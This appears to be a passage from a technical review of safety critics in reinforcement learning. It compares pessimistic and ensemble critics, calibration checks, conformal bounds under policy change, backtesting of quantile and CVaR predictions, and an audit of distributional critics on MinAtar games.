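A designer can also make a single critic pessimistic without measuring disagreement. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, add a term to the critic's loss that raises the estimated failure probability of actions the current policy would choose and lowers that of actions in the stored data. For a critic that stores a separate value for each state and action, the loss is lowest at

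Q = target + w × (π/β − 1)

Here w is the weight of the extra term, π is the probability that the current policy picks the action, and β is the action's frequency in the data from that state. Suppose w is 0.05, two actions both have a target of 0.10, and the policy picks each half the time. If the first action makes up 10% of the data and the second 90%, the first action's estimate rises to 0.30 and the second's falls slightly, to 0.078. The critic therefore overestimates on average over the policy's choices, though not for every action.

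The ratio π/β can detect some of the missing data that an ensemble would, because it is large where the policy has moved away from the data. But it compares actions only in states that the agent has already visited, so the term does not directly raise the estimate for a state that the agent has never reached.

Across five simulated robot tasks, Bharadhwaj and colleagues report up to 50% fewer failures than earlier methods. One of those methods, which used an ensemble of safety critics, also eventually reached nearly zero failures, but the conservative critic got there much earlier. Some failures occurred even with the permitted failure probability set to 0, mainly because the critic was inaccurate early in training.

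*Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) argues that this kind of overestimation flattens the cost signal. A policy learns to avoid danger from the critic's slope, which is how much the predicted cost changes when the action changes. Adding the same amount everywhere wouldn't change the slope, but a failure probability can't exceed 1. If the critic raises its prediction for safe ground from 0 to 0.5 while its prediction for the hazard stays at 1, the difference that guides the policy halves.

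The Uncertain Safety Critic instead concentrates the pessimism on samples that are both uncertain and costly, using one network rather than an ensemble. A sample gets a high uncertainty score when the critic's output for it depends on the network's weights in a way that few other samples in the training batch share. This score measures how unusual a sample is within its batch, which is only a rough guide to how scarce such data are overall. The method also pulls the critic's predictions for the most uncertain samples toward an average of costs from similar samples.

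The paper's headline results are about 40% fewer safety violations and an 83% lower error in the slope of the predicted cost. The 40% is relative to an agent with no safety mechanism, whose cost in one button-pressing task was 9.50, compared with 6.01 for the new critic. An ordinary safety critic and the conservative critic both had lower costs than the new critic in that task, at 5.96 and 5.57. The 83% is relative to the ordinary critic in a single navigation task, where the error fell from 0.58 to 0.10. The conservative critic's error was 1.95, which supports the objection that it distorts the slope.

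The table gives average cost per episode during training and in ten runs afterwards. The budget is 5 in all three tasks.

| Task | Phase | Ordinary critic | Conservative critic | Uncertain Safety Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal2 | training | 5.65 | 5.28 | 5.05 |
| CarGoal2 | afterwards | 31.2 | 27.0 | 20.2 |
| CarButton1 | training | 5.96 | 5.57 | 6.01 |
| CarButton1 | afterwards | 0 | 7.9 | 15.9 |
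| CarButton2 | training | 4.04 | 6.49 | 6.32 |
| CarButton2 | afterwards | 0 | 14.1 | 13.6 |

The Uncertain Safety Critic's clearest advantage here is higher reward. During training in CarButton2, agents using it earned 7.69, compared with 6.45 with the conservative critic and 2.48 with the ordinary one. After training, the ordinary critic achieved perfect safety in that task, but with a reward of only 0.11. None of the three reliably kept the agent within budget while it did the task well.

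Two of the printed formulas are worth checking before reimplementing the method. Bethell and colleagues describe a penalty that raises the estimated cost of alternative actions, but minimising the printed loss lowers that estimate. The averaging formula also uses the neighbours' single-step costs, although the critic is supposed to predict the total future cost.

### When members err together

Disagreement reveals only the errors that members don't share. Suppose each member's error has standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. The variance of the error in the mean of M members is then

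σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

The expected variance between members, however, is only (1 − ρ)σ². With five members and ρ = 0.8, the mean is typically wrong by 0.92σ, while the standard deviation between members is about 0.45σ, roughly half the true error. Using 100 members would reduce the error in the mean only to 0.90σ, because averaging doesn't remove the error that the members share.

Ensemble members can make the same error for several reasons. The data may contain no example of the failure, as when all five tries of action B were lucky. The labels may be wrong in the same way for every member, as they can be for the last states before a time limit. Networks with the same architecture may also extrapolate in the same direction. If braking distance grew slowly with speed throughout the data, every member may predict that it also grows slowly on ice.

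An ensemble can also miss uncertainty that comes from a missing input. CARL's models learned from cars of many widths without receiving the width. If half of those cars would clip a corner, every ensemble member should learn a probability near 0.5, and more data of the same kind will bring them closer to it. Because the members agree, the uncertainty looks like chance, even though measuring the car would show whether it will clip the corner.

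Training the policy can make the problem worse. If the policy avoids actions on which ensemble members disagree, it drifts toward actions on which they agree, including any that they all wrongly consider safe. Data from those actions will correct the mistake, but the agent may have to fail in order to collect it. Some methods, such as ORAC, instead reward disagreement during exploration, which collects the missing data sooner but at some risk.

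A designer can test for shared errors by leaving one kind of hazard out of training and checking whether the members' predictions diverge more when the agent meets it. The test should use several hazards, because the predictions may diverge for an odd-looking obstacle but all be confidently wrong about a wet floor that looks dry. A later section covers a 2026 audit that included a five-member ensemble, and another covers the compute needed to train and run the extra members.

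## Checking whether predicted probabilities match outcomes

Five critics can agree on a 10% chance of a fall and all be wrong, so a designer has to compare their predictions with outcomes. The designer collects many states where the prediction was about 0.1, runs the policy onward from each one, and counts the falls. The predictor is calibrated if about one in ten of those states leads to a fall and the predicted and observed rates also match at every other predicted value. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) writes this as E[Y | X] = X, where X is the prediction and Y is 1 if the failure happens and 0 if not.

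### Calibration and ranking

A reliability diagram compares predicted probabilities with outcomes. The designer sorts the predictions into bins (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) and plots each bin's observed failure rate against its average prediction. A calibrated predictor's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean that the predictor overestimates the probability of failure.

The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number:

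ECE = sum over bins of (share of states in the bin) × |observed failure rate − average prediction|

The Brier score is the mean of (p − y)², the squared difference between each predicted probability p and its outcome y. It doesn't require grouping predictions into bins. Lower scores are better.

Ranking states by risk is a separate ability, usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure state gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen safe state, with ties counting half. It depends only on the order of the predictions, so halving all of them leaves it unchanged.

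In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 states are near a ledge, and 40% of them lead to failure. Of the other 800, 2.5% lead to failure, so 100 states lead to failure in total.

| Predictor | Output near the ledge | Output elsewhere | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.40 | 0.025 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.068 |
| Trained on half-and-half batches | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.130 |
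| Always the base rate | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.090 |

The second predictor ranks states as well as the first but predicts more than double the actual risk near the ledge. The third is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it predicts the same risk at the ledge as in the open.

The Brier score reflects both abilities, because it splits into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + base-rate variance

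Miscalibration is the average squared gap between prediction and failure rate. Resolution is how much the failure rate varies between groups with different predictions. The second predictor's score is 0.063 − 0.0225 + 0.09 = 0.130, which is worse than the constant's 0.09, even though the second predictor would be far more useful once someone had corrected its scale. (When the groups are bins, *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) shows that the split is exact only for a predictor whose outputs have been rounded to their bin averages.)

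Some models rank cases well but give poorly calibrated probabilities, and others do the opposite. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), a logistic regression model for kidney disease ranked 61 test cases perfectly (AUROC 1.00) but wrongly flagged 61% of the people without the disease. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) found that support vector machines, an older type of classifier, were among the best calibrated models in its comparison but among the worst at ranking. It argues that poor ranking is the more serious fault, because a designer can repair calibration after training.

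When failures are rare, a low ECE or Brier score is little evidence that a predictor is good. If 0.25% of states lead to failure, a predictor that always outputs 0 scores 0.0025 on both. A designer should compare the Brier score with that of a predictor that always outputs the base rate, and compute ECE using bins with equal numbers of states, since equal-width bins would put almost every prediction in the lowest bin.

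### Undoing the effect of balanced batches

Training on half-and-half batches, as Lipton and colleagues did for their fear model, inflates the outputs by a known amount. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, gives the standard correction:

corrected p = pr / (pr + (1 − p)s)

Here r is the true failure rate divided by the rate in the training batches, and s is the same ratio for safe states. If the true failure rate is 1% and half of each training batch is failures, r = 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and s = 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. An output of 0.9 then becomes 0.018/(0.018 + 0.198) = 0.083.

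The batches made failures 99 times more common relative to safe states. An output of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, therefore corresponds to true odds of 9 to 99, a 1 in 12 chance of failure. An output of 0.5 corresponds to the base rate of 0.01, and only an output of 0.99 means an even chance of failure. If 80% of each batch came from failures, as in Ju, Peters and Arenz's critic, an output of 0.9 would mean a 2.2% chance of failure.

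The correction is exact only if rebalancing changes the proportions of the two classes but not the mix of examples within each class. Several predictors described earlier don't meet this condition. Lipton and colleagues' danger buffer retains catastrophes that occurred under old policies, *CoFreeVLA* oversamples near misses, and Ju, Peters and Arenz weight each unsafe state by its distance from the failure.

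Liu's experiments include such a case with SMOTE, a popular rebalancing method that creates artificial rare examples by interpolating between real ones, and so changes the mix within the rare class. The formula did not help, and ECE rose from 0.090 to 0.096. Fitting a correction to held-out data reduced ECE to 0.026.

Discarding safe examples until the classes were equal harmed calibration much more. On a dataset with 70 common cases for each rare one, it raised ECE from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes most of this increase to the small training set that remained, about 50 examples, because a balanced random sample of the same size did equally badly. But that sample was also balanced, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a small training set from the effect of wrong class proportions.

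Liu also found that weighting the rare class more heavily in the loss hardly affected calibration. That result comes from tree-based models and shouldn't be assumed to hold for neural networks trained with cross-entropy, where weighting failures 99 times more heavily shifts the best output exactly as training on batches with equal numbers of failures and non-failures does.

Rebalancing may not even improve the ranking. For logistic regression, *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* found that rebalancing did not improve AUROC and made the models strongly overestimate the probability of the rare class, more so the rarer the class was. The review *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) found that none of the 71 empirical studies it covered reported a calibration measure.

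### Fitting a correction to held-out data

When the formula doesn't apply, the designer can learn the correction from episodes that the predictor never trained on. These episodes must contain failures at their natural rate.

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped logistic curve, with only two parameters, that relates the predictor's score to the observed failure rate. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024) warn in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* against applying it automatically to a model trained on rebalanced data. Platt scaling may be appropriate if it would also have calibrated the same model trained on the full data.

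Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher output never means a lower risk. It sorts the held-out states by output and merges neighbouring groups wherever the failure rate falls as the output rises. Suppose the outputs 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 each occur in 100 states, which lead to 2, 1 and 9 failures respectively. The first two groups are in the wrong order, so they merge and both get 1.5%, while the third gets 9%. The method never reverses a ranking, but it can create ties. It can also pull the probabilities for rare warnings down to the base rate, which the next section discusses.

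### How many episodes a check needs

In that example, one more or one fewer failure would change the first two estimates by a third. Calibration is hard to check for rare failures because almost all the evidence comes from the failures.

If n independent episodes produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate p solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n. After 1,000 episodes without a failure, the true rate could therefore still be as high as about 0.3%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 episodes without a failure.

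Estimating the failure rate takes more episodes. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a designer needs 100,000 episodes to expect ten failures. If exactly ten occur, the 95% interval runs from 0.5 to 1.8 failures per 10,000 episodes. At 20 seconds per episode, this takes 23 days of continuous running, which is easy to split across many simulators but rarely possible on one physical robot.

Those ten failures are enough to estimate only the overall rate. A reliability diagram divides them among its bins, so each bin has fewer. Counting steps instead of episodes doesn't help, because steps from the same episode aren't independent.

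### Predicting safety from camera images

*How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) is the most detailed calibration study of short-horizon predictors. Its predictors take a short sequence of camera images and the controller's actions, and estimate the probability that the system will be safe k steps later. This differs slightly from the chance of failure within H steps, since a car that leaves the track and returns before step k counts as safe.

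They used three tasks. In the first, a simulated racing car has to stay on its track, with k up to 180. In the second, a simulated cart has to keep a pole within 6 degrees of upright, with k up to 30. In the third, a small physical car called a Donkey Car has to stay in the right-hand lane, with k up to 90. People labelled over 10,000 of the Donkey Car's images.

The study compares two designs. A direct predictor estimates safety directly from past images. A forecasting predictor compresses the images into short codes, predicts the future codes, and then estimates whether the predicted scene is safe. For each design, the table gives the best result among four predictors at the longest horizon. F1 is a score out of 100 for yes-or-no predictions that balances the two kinds of error. A missed failure is an unsafe outcome that the predictor classed as safe.

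| Task | Direct: F1 | Forecasting: F1 | Direct: missed failures | Forecasting: missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car, 180 steps | 75.1 | 79.0 | 42.8% | 34.3% |
| Cart and pole, 30 steps | 95.2 | 95.2 | 34.4% | 28.3% |
| Donkey Car, 90 steps | 77.2 | 77.2 | 38.7% | 36.7% |

Mao and colleagues conclude that forecasting predictors do better at long horizons, but by F1 score this is true only for the racing car. Forecasting predictors have a more consistent advantage in how many failures they miss, though even the best versions miss more than a quarter.

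They tried seven methods of recalibrating the outputs and chose the one with the lowest ECE on held-out data. Isotonic regression worked best for the racing car, and an average of several nearly isotonic fits worked best for the other two tasks. The next table gives ECE before and after recalibration for a direct convolutional network (CNN) and for the VQ-Transformer, a forecasting predictor whose image codes come from a fixed learned set.

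| Task | Steps ahead | CNN: before | CNN: after | VQ-Transformer: before | VQ-Transformer: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 60 | 0.072 | 0.008 | 0.014 | 0.001 |
| Racing car | 180 | 0.139 | 0.009 | 0.052 | below 0.001 |
| Cart and pole | 10 | 0.135 | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| Cart and pole | 30 | 0.739 | 0.006 | 0.259 | 0.011 |
| Donkey Car | 30 | 0.066 | 0.029 | 0.066 | 0.004 |
| Donkey Car | 90 | 0.280 | 0.075 | 0.221 | 0.146 |

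Recalibration helped in nearly every case, though much less on the physical car at 90 steps. Some of the uncalibrated figures can't be right, because ECE can never exceed the square root of the Brier score on the same data. The CNN's uncalibrated Brier score for the cart at 30 steps is 0.190, which limits ECE to about 0.44, but the paper reports 0.739. The improvement is believable, but its size is less certain.

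### Why the 2023 and 2025 results differ

An earlier study, *How Safe Am I Given What I See?* (Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin, 2023), reached the opposite conclusion about the two designs. At 200 steps on the racing car, a direct LSTM (a network that processes images in sequence) had an F1 of 72.3, and the forecasting LSTM had 60.2 with the better of its two scene evaluators. At 27 steps on the cart, the direct LSTM had 86.7 and the forecasting LSTM had 51.2.

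The 2025 study added Transformers, the VQ image codes and an evaluator that works on the codes directly. Its forecasting LSTM scored 73.6 at 180 steps on the racing car, up from 63.6 in the earlier study, but still trailed the direct LSTM, which scored about 75 in both. The forecasting Transformer overtook the direct LSTM on that task only with VQ codes, scoring 79.0 with them and 70.2 with ordinary codes. On the cart at 30 steps, switching to VQ codes lowered its F1 from 95.2 to 88.2.

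Predicting the time to the first violation did not work well in either study, but Mani and colleagues' steps-to-cost model suggests that it can work, at least with low-dimensional inputs and coarse time bins.

Both studies argue that predicting a probability is easier than predicting a yes-or-no label at long horizons, but the 2023 figures suggest that the direct LSTM stayed calibrated partly by becoming less informative. As the horizon grew from 20 to 200 steps, its recalibrated ECE stayed below 0.02, while its Brier score rose from 0.029 to 0.195. A constant output of 0.5 would score 0.25, because the test data were half safe and half unsafe.

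A predictor calibrated on the balanced test data overestimates the probability of failure wherever failures are rarer. If only 1% of real outcomes were unsafe, the same correction as before would reduce a predicted failure probability of 90% to about 8%.

### Unfamiliar images

Mao and colleagues also tested their safety classifier on 500 heavily distorted images per task, because forecast images are often distorted. The share of unsafe scenes it classed as safe rose from 0.4% on normal images to 53% on distorted ones for the racing car, from 0.5% to 22% for the cart, and from 2.7% to 18% for the Donkey Car.

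The remedy adapts the evaluator to each new image without needing a label. It makes several altered copies of the image, for example by rotating it or changing its contrast, averages the predictions, and updates the network by one step to make that average more confident. This cut the misses on distorted images to 7%, 17% and 9%.

However, more decisive outputs aren't necessarily better calibrated. The adjustment pushes probabilities toward 0 or 1 whether or not the evidence justifies it. The study reports only classification errors for this test, so it doesn't show whether events given an adapted probability of 0.9 still happen about 90% of the time.

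### What a conformal bound covers

Conformal prediction uses past errors to bound the next one, without assuming that the model is accurate. If a designer records the prediction error in each of 99 held-out episodes, there is at least a 95% probability that the error in the next episode will be no larger than the 95th smallest of those 99 errors. This requires only that all 100 episodes, including the new one, are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to occur in any order.

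Mao and colleagues estimate bounds on the calibration error of predicted safety probabilities. They sort held-out predictions into bins of equal size, repeatedly draw groups of samples from each bin, and record the gap between each group's average prediction and its observed rate of safe outcomes. They use a high quantile of these gaps as the bin's error bound. With a 95% target, the bounds covered 96.2% of the errors on test data for the racing car, 96.1% for the cart and 98.5% for the Donkey Car.

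The average bounds were 0.092, 0.041 and 0.063, so a racing-car prediction of 0.80 typically becomes a range of 0.71 to 0.89. The first two averages match those in the 2023 study to four decimal places, although the predictors had changed. *How Safe Am I Given What I See?* (Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin, 2024), the published version of that study, gives 0.022 and 0.0041 instead. The typical width of the intervals is therefore uncertain by a factor of four to ten.

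The theorem covers only the average of a group drawn from a bin, although all three papers describe the interval as containing the true probability of safety in 95% of cases. For example, every state in a bin might get a prediction of 0.9 when half of them are certain to stay safe and the other half have a 20% chance of failing. The bin's average would then be exactly right, even though every individual prediction would be off by 0.1.

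The algorithm in the 2025 paper fixes the interval width for each bin in advance, although the paper also suggests that the intervals widen in unfamiliar situations. An unfamiliar image with a confident prediction gets the same interval as a familiar image in the same bin.

### When the policy changes

Exchangeability fails as soon as the policy changes, because the new policy produces different episodes. Even using the error bound to choose actions can cause this. If a robot keeps a wider distance from people because its error bound is large, people will react differently, and the old errors no longer apply.

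In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) measured how often a prediction bound held in a simulation of a car and a pedestrian. The pedestrian moves away from the car, but the model that predicts the pedestrian's path doesn't account for this. The bound was a radius around the predicted path that should have contained the real path 90% of the time. When the researchers kept the first calibration throughout, coverage fell to nearly zero. Recalibrating after each policy update also gave almost no coverage in the early rounds, because each new radius came from data collected under the previous policy.

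Their correction enlarges the radius before deploying the new policy:

new radius ≥ radius calibrated on the current policy + β × size of the policy change

β is a limit on how far the pedestrian's path can shift per unit of change in the car's actions. With this addition, coverage stayed at the 90% target. In a second test with simulated drones, every method avoided all collisions, because the other drones had learned to avoid them and hardly reacted to the policy change.

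The correction requires a value for β, which is hard to bound for a neural policy on a complicated robot. Another approach gives more weight to old episodes that the new policy would be more likely to produce. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that the required probability ratios are hard to evaluate in high-dimensional problems, which has limited the use of such methods.

The follow-up paper *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example. Every run is safe under the policy that collected the calibration data, but the controller's model has the effect of its actions backwards, so adding the calibrated safety margin makes the controller push the system out of the safe region. A designer who can't bound the effect of a policy update should stop relying on the old calibration and collect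 new episodes under the new policy.

### Checking a predicted quantile or CVaR

A distributional critic is harder to check because each episode has only one total cost, which can't show whether a predicted quantile or CVaR was right. Banks have the same problem with market losses, and most of the available tests come from finance, where CVaR is called expected shortfall.

To check a predicted quantile, the designer counts how often realised costs exceed it. If the predicted 95% quantiles are right and costs vary smoothly, about 5% of realised costs should exceed them. In 200 independent episodes that means about ten, and anything from 4 to 16 would be unremarkable. Each realised cost must be summed from the state where the critic made its prediction, using the critic's discount factor. *Elicitability and backtesting* (2016) notes that the simple binomial count holds for forecasts one step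 ahead and that longer forecasts need more elaborate statistics. Consecutive states share most of their future costs, so their outcomes are not independent, and the easiest solution is to use one state per episode.

A critic that outputs the same overall 95% quantile in every state passes this test, but it does not distinguish risky states from safe ones. Similarly, a predictor that always outputs the base rate is well calibrated but uninformative about individual states. The designer should therefore count exceedances separately for different kinds of state, or compare critics by their quantile loss on held-out episodes. *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) gives this loss as a suitable score for quantiles, and it is the same loss that trains a quantile critic.

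No score computed from a predicted CVaR and the realised cost has an average that is always lowest at the true CVaR. *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* (2015) shows that such a score exists for CVaR and the matching quantile together, so a designer should check them as a pair.

The designer can check a predicted CVaR with the threshold formula from the section on distributional critics. With z as the predicted quantile, the designer computes z + max(C − z, 0)/α for each episode and compares the average with the predicted CVaR. If z is right, the average should match the true CVaR. A wrong z can only raise the average, so an average above the prediction means that either the predicted CVaR is too low or the predicted quantile is wrong.

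This check needs a lot of data. For action B, with z = 0 and α = 0.1, the computed value is 1,000 in one episode out of ten and 0 in the rest. The average is 100, the correct value, but the standard deviation is 300. The standard error is therefore 30 after 100 episodes, and reducing it to 10 takes 900 episodes.

*Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2016) tests CVaR indirectly, through several quantiles in the tail. For CVaR at 0.1, a designer could use the 90%, 92.5%, 95% and 97.5% quantiles and check that about 2.5% of costs fall in each of the four bands above the 90% quantile. This suits a quantile critic, which computes CVaR by averaging those same outputs. However, a cost far above the top quantile counts the same as one just above it, so the test can miss errors in the predicted size of the worst costs. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) offers a framework for checking the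 predicted distribution of extreme outcomes directly, but the designer still has to observe enough of them.

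## Testing tail estimates where they would change a decision

A distributional critic can pass checks that average over many states and still be wrong in the few states where its tail estimate would change the agent's choice. In *Auditing the Risk Claims of Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (the first version of *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*), Prasad (2026) finds those states and compares the critic's predictions with thousands of simulated outcomes. Prasad's critics predict reward, so the dangerous tail is the low one, but the same procedure works for cost.

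### Finding the predicted trade-offs

If one action is at least as good as another at every quantile, every sensible risk measure prefers it, and the shape of the tail can't change the decision. The tail matters only when each action is better at some quantiles. Prasad finds such cases with the excess Wasserstein gap:

excess = Wasserstein distance − |difference in means|

The Wasserstein distance between two actions is the average absolute difference between their quantiles, matched in order. Suppose a critic has ten quantiles, which are all 10 for action A, and nine 0s and one 100 for action B. For comparison, suppose also that action D costs 10 nine times in ten and 110 otherwise, and that action E always costs 8.

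| Pair | Wasserstein distance | Difference in means | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | (9 × 10 + 90)/10 = 18 | 0 | 18 |
| A and D | (9 × 0 + 100)/10 = 10 | 10 | 0 |
| E and B | (9 × 8 + 92)/10 = 16.4 | 2 | 14.4 |

D has a much worse tail than A, but the excess is 0 because D's cost is never lower than A's, so there is no trade-off. For E and B the excess is large, yet the mean and CVaR at 0.1 both favour E. A positive excess therefore shows that some risk measure (here the median) would reverse the ranking by the mean, but it does not show that CVaR would.

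The excess also doesn't measure errors the two actions share. If both carry a 10% risk of a fall and the critic estimates 0% for both, the excess is 0. Such an audit tests whether a critic can choose between actions, but provides little evidence about whether its output would work as an alarm.

### Running the audit

For each trained agent, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the agent with 5% random actions until it has visited 2,000 distinct states. In each state, take the two actions with the best predicted means and compute their excess from the critic's output.
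2. Rank the states by excess and choose 49, seven from each of seven bands that run from the top 0.5% to the bottom half.
3. Save copies of the simulator from up to 16 visits to each chosen state.
4. For each of the two actions, run 2,000 rollouts. Each one restores a saved copy, gives it a new random seed, forces the action, and then follows the agent's normal policy until the game ends or 1,000 steps pass.
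5. Compute the real excess from the two sets of discounted returns and apply two tests.

The first test checks whether a trade-off is real. It randomly splits one action's returns into two halves 200 times and computes the excess between the halves each time. Any such excess is noise, so the test confirms a trade-off if the measured excess is larger than noise would plausibly produce. The second test checks whether the critic's prediction is too high. It resamples the returns 500 times, recomputes the excess each time, and refutes the prediction if it is higher than 97.5% of the results. Because hundreds of tests will produce some false positives, Prasad applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to limit the expected share of false findings to 10%.

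Prasad made two mistakes before settling on this design, and each produced a convincing but wrong audit. The first was to copy the simulator with Python's `deepcopy`, which also copies its random number generator. All the rollouts then replayed the same future, so every real trade-off disappeared and the audit classed all the predicted risk as false. Prasad noticed because a game with randomly appearing enemies had become deterministic. Some simulators avoid this problem by default. According to Farama's *Source code for shimmy.atari_env*, the shimmy Atari interface leaves the generator out of a saved state unless the user asks for it.

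The second mistake was to treat any measured excess above 0.05 as real. For example, two samples from the same distribution might be {1, 2, 4, 7} and {0, 3, 5, 6}. Both have a mean of 3.5, but their sorted values differ by 1 at every position, so the excess is 1 even though there is no trade-off. In one Breakout state with highly variable returns, two samples of 200 rollouts had an average excess of about 0.07 from noise alone, and 5% of such pairs had an excess above 0.22. Under the fixed threshold, two-thirds of the predictions counted as confirmed. The noise shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so using 2,000 rollouts reduces it to about a third, and the random splits measure the remaining noise in each state.

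### What the audit found

Prasad audited 33 agents on MinAtar, a set of Atari games simplified to a ten-by-ten grid. There were 15 QR-DQN, nine C51 and nine IQN agents, spread evenly over three games. The table shows the share of predicted trade-offs that the second test refuted, and the correlation between predicted and measured excess.

| Critic | Game | Refuted, top 2% of ranking | Refuted, rest | Correlation |
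|---|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | Breakout | 84% | 20% | 0.02 |
| QR-DQN | Seaquest | 84% | 15% | −0.01 |
| QR-DQN | Asterix | 66% | 5% | −0.04 |
| C51 | Breakout | 81% | 10% | 0.02 |
| C51 | Seaquest | 95% | 16% | 0.05 |
| C51 | Asterix | 57% | 5% | −0.11 |
| IQN | Breakout | 64% | 7% | 0.08 |
| IQN | Seaquest | 79% | 7% | −0.11 |
| IQN | Asterix | 40% | 8% | −0.08 |

The lower rates in the rest of the ranking don't mean that those predictions were better, because a small predicted excess is hard to refute even if it is false.

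The clearest failures are visible without statistical tests. In 14 of the 70 top-ranked QR-DQN states in Breakout, the ball was already lost and all 2,000 futures gave exactly the same return, but the critics predicted wide distributions that crossed, with an excess of up to 0.44.

More training didn't lower the refuted share. In three Breakout agents, it was 81% after 500,000 steps and 83% after 3 million, even though the average score rose from 8.6 to 14.4. The false trade-offs also differed between agents, whereas a real property of the game should have appeared in all of them. When Prasad gave a top-ranked state to the other QR-DQN agents trained on the same game, they typically reproduced only 3.8% of the predicted excess.

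After correction, the first test confirmed no trade-offs in any of the nine rows. This is weak evidence against the critic, because the test doesn't use the critic's predictions. It measures only whether the game contains a trade-off, and these games apparently contain very few. If the real excess is close to zero everywhere, its correlation with any prediction will also be close to zero, however good the critic is. Prasad also shuffled the predictions among states and found nearly the same refuted share (81%, against 79% for the real order). This comparison has the same problem, since shuffling can't make the predictions much worse when the right answer is zero in almost every state.

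Real trade-offs may also exist even though none were confirmed. With 200 random splits, the smallest p-value the usual formula can give is 1/201. For 245 pooled states, a p-value that small passes the correction only if at least 13 states reach it, so 12 obvious trade-offs would all go unconfirmed. The published counts fit this explanation. When Prasad corrected each QR-DQN run separately, three runs had detections, and each had exactly three, the minimum possible for 49 states. Chance alone should produce about one p-value of 1/201 in every four runs, so some of those nine trade-offs are probably real. Using several thousand splits per state would fix the problem with little extra computation, since it requires no new rollouts.

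### A game with known risks

An audit might confirm nothing because it is unable to detect anything. To check for this, Prasad built RiskyGrid, a ten-step corridor where the agent chooses at each step between a guaranteed reward of 0.5 and an even chance of 0.5 + g or 0.5 − g. Both options have the same mean reward, and the agent can see the size of g, which ranges from 0 to 2.

Here the audit confirmed a trade-off in 143 of 147 states (97%), and in the other four, g was 0. Predicted and measured excess correlated at 0.92, and the test refuted none of the 42 top-ranked predictions. In a weaker version with g between 0 and 0.4, the audit confirmed 96% to 100% of the real trade-offs at every size, and the correlation was 0.89. The audit can therefore detect trade-offs of the size that the MinAtar critics predicted.

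In the fainter version, the critics also erred in the other direction. They ranked the gambles well but underestimated the excess by more than half. At g = 0.4 the measured excess averaged 0.350 and the critics predicted 0.165. At g = 0.1 the figures were 0.082 and 0.018. The second test misses this error because it checks only for predictions that are too high, so a critic that predicted no trade-offs at all would always pass. This is a serious gap for safety, where a missed risk usually does more harm than a false alarm.

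RiskyGrid agents also bootstrap, so bootstrapping alone can't explain the false trade-offs in MinAtar. Prasad attributes them to bootstrapping from a changing policy with an imperfect network, and argues that the quantile method is not the cause because C51 has the same fault. No experiment isolates these factors. RiskyGrid is also a very easy test, because its episodes are short and the size of every gamble is visible.

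### Choosing the safer action

Prasad then tested whether choosing by the critics' CVaR at 0.1 gives the safer action, using only top-ranked states where the two actions' real CVaRs clearly differed. The table compares this with choosing by each critic's mean.

| Critic | Game | Safer action, by CVaR | Safer action, by mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | Breakout | 81% | 44% |
| QR-DQN | Seaquest | 34% | 63% |
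| QR-DQN | Asterix | 52% | 48% |
| C51 | Breakout | 65% | 71% |
| C51 | Seaquest | 28% | 56% |
| C51 | Asterix | 36% | 57% |
| IQN | Breakout | 79% | 42% |
| IQN | Seaquest | 51% | 49% |
| IQN | Asterix | 47% | 73% |

For QR-DQN, choosing by CVaR was a real improvement in Breakout but worse than chance in Seaquest, and nothing in the critic's output showed beforehand which to expect. The samples are small. The QR-DQN rows use 27, 35 and 27 states, and C51's apparent loss to the mean in Breakout is a difference of one state out of 17. The Seaquest result is only just significant at this CVaR level (p = 0.045), but it is stronger at 0.25, where the critic picked the safer action 24% of the time.

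Much of the error may come from the predicted means. When there is no real trade-off, the action with the better CVaR also has the better mean, so a critic with accurate means would pick it. In Breakout, the QR-DQN critics predicted a better mean for the wrong action more than half the time.

### Attempts at repair

Prasad tried three fixes, each with three agents per game. One was to train QR-DQN to choose actions by CVaR at 0.25 instead of the mean. Another was to average the quantiles of five QR-DQN critics trained on the same data. The table shows what share of the top 2% of the ranking was refuted.

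| Critic | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QR-DQN | 84% | 84% | 66% |
| Trained on CVaR | 98% | 95% | 88% |
| One ensemble member | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| Average of five members | 81% | 98% | 57% |

Training on CVaR did not improve the results. The agent picked the action with the best CVaR separately at each step, the shortcut that Lim and Malik proved unreliable, so the finding doesn't apply to their corrected method.

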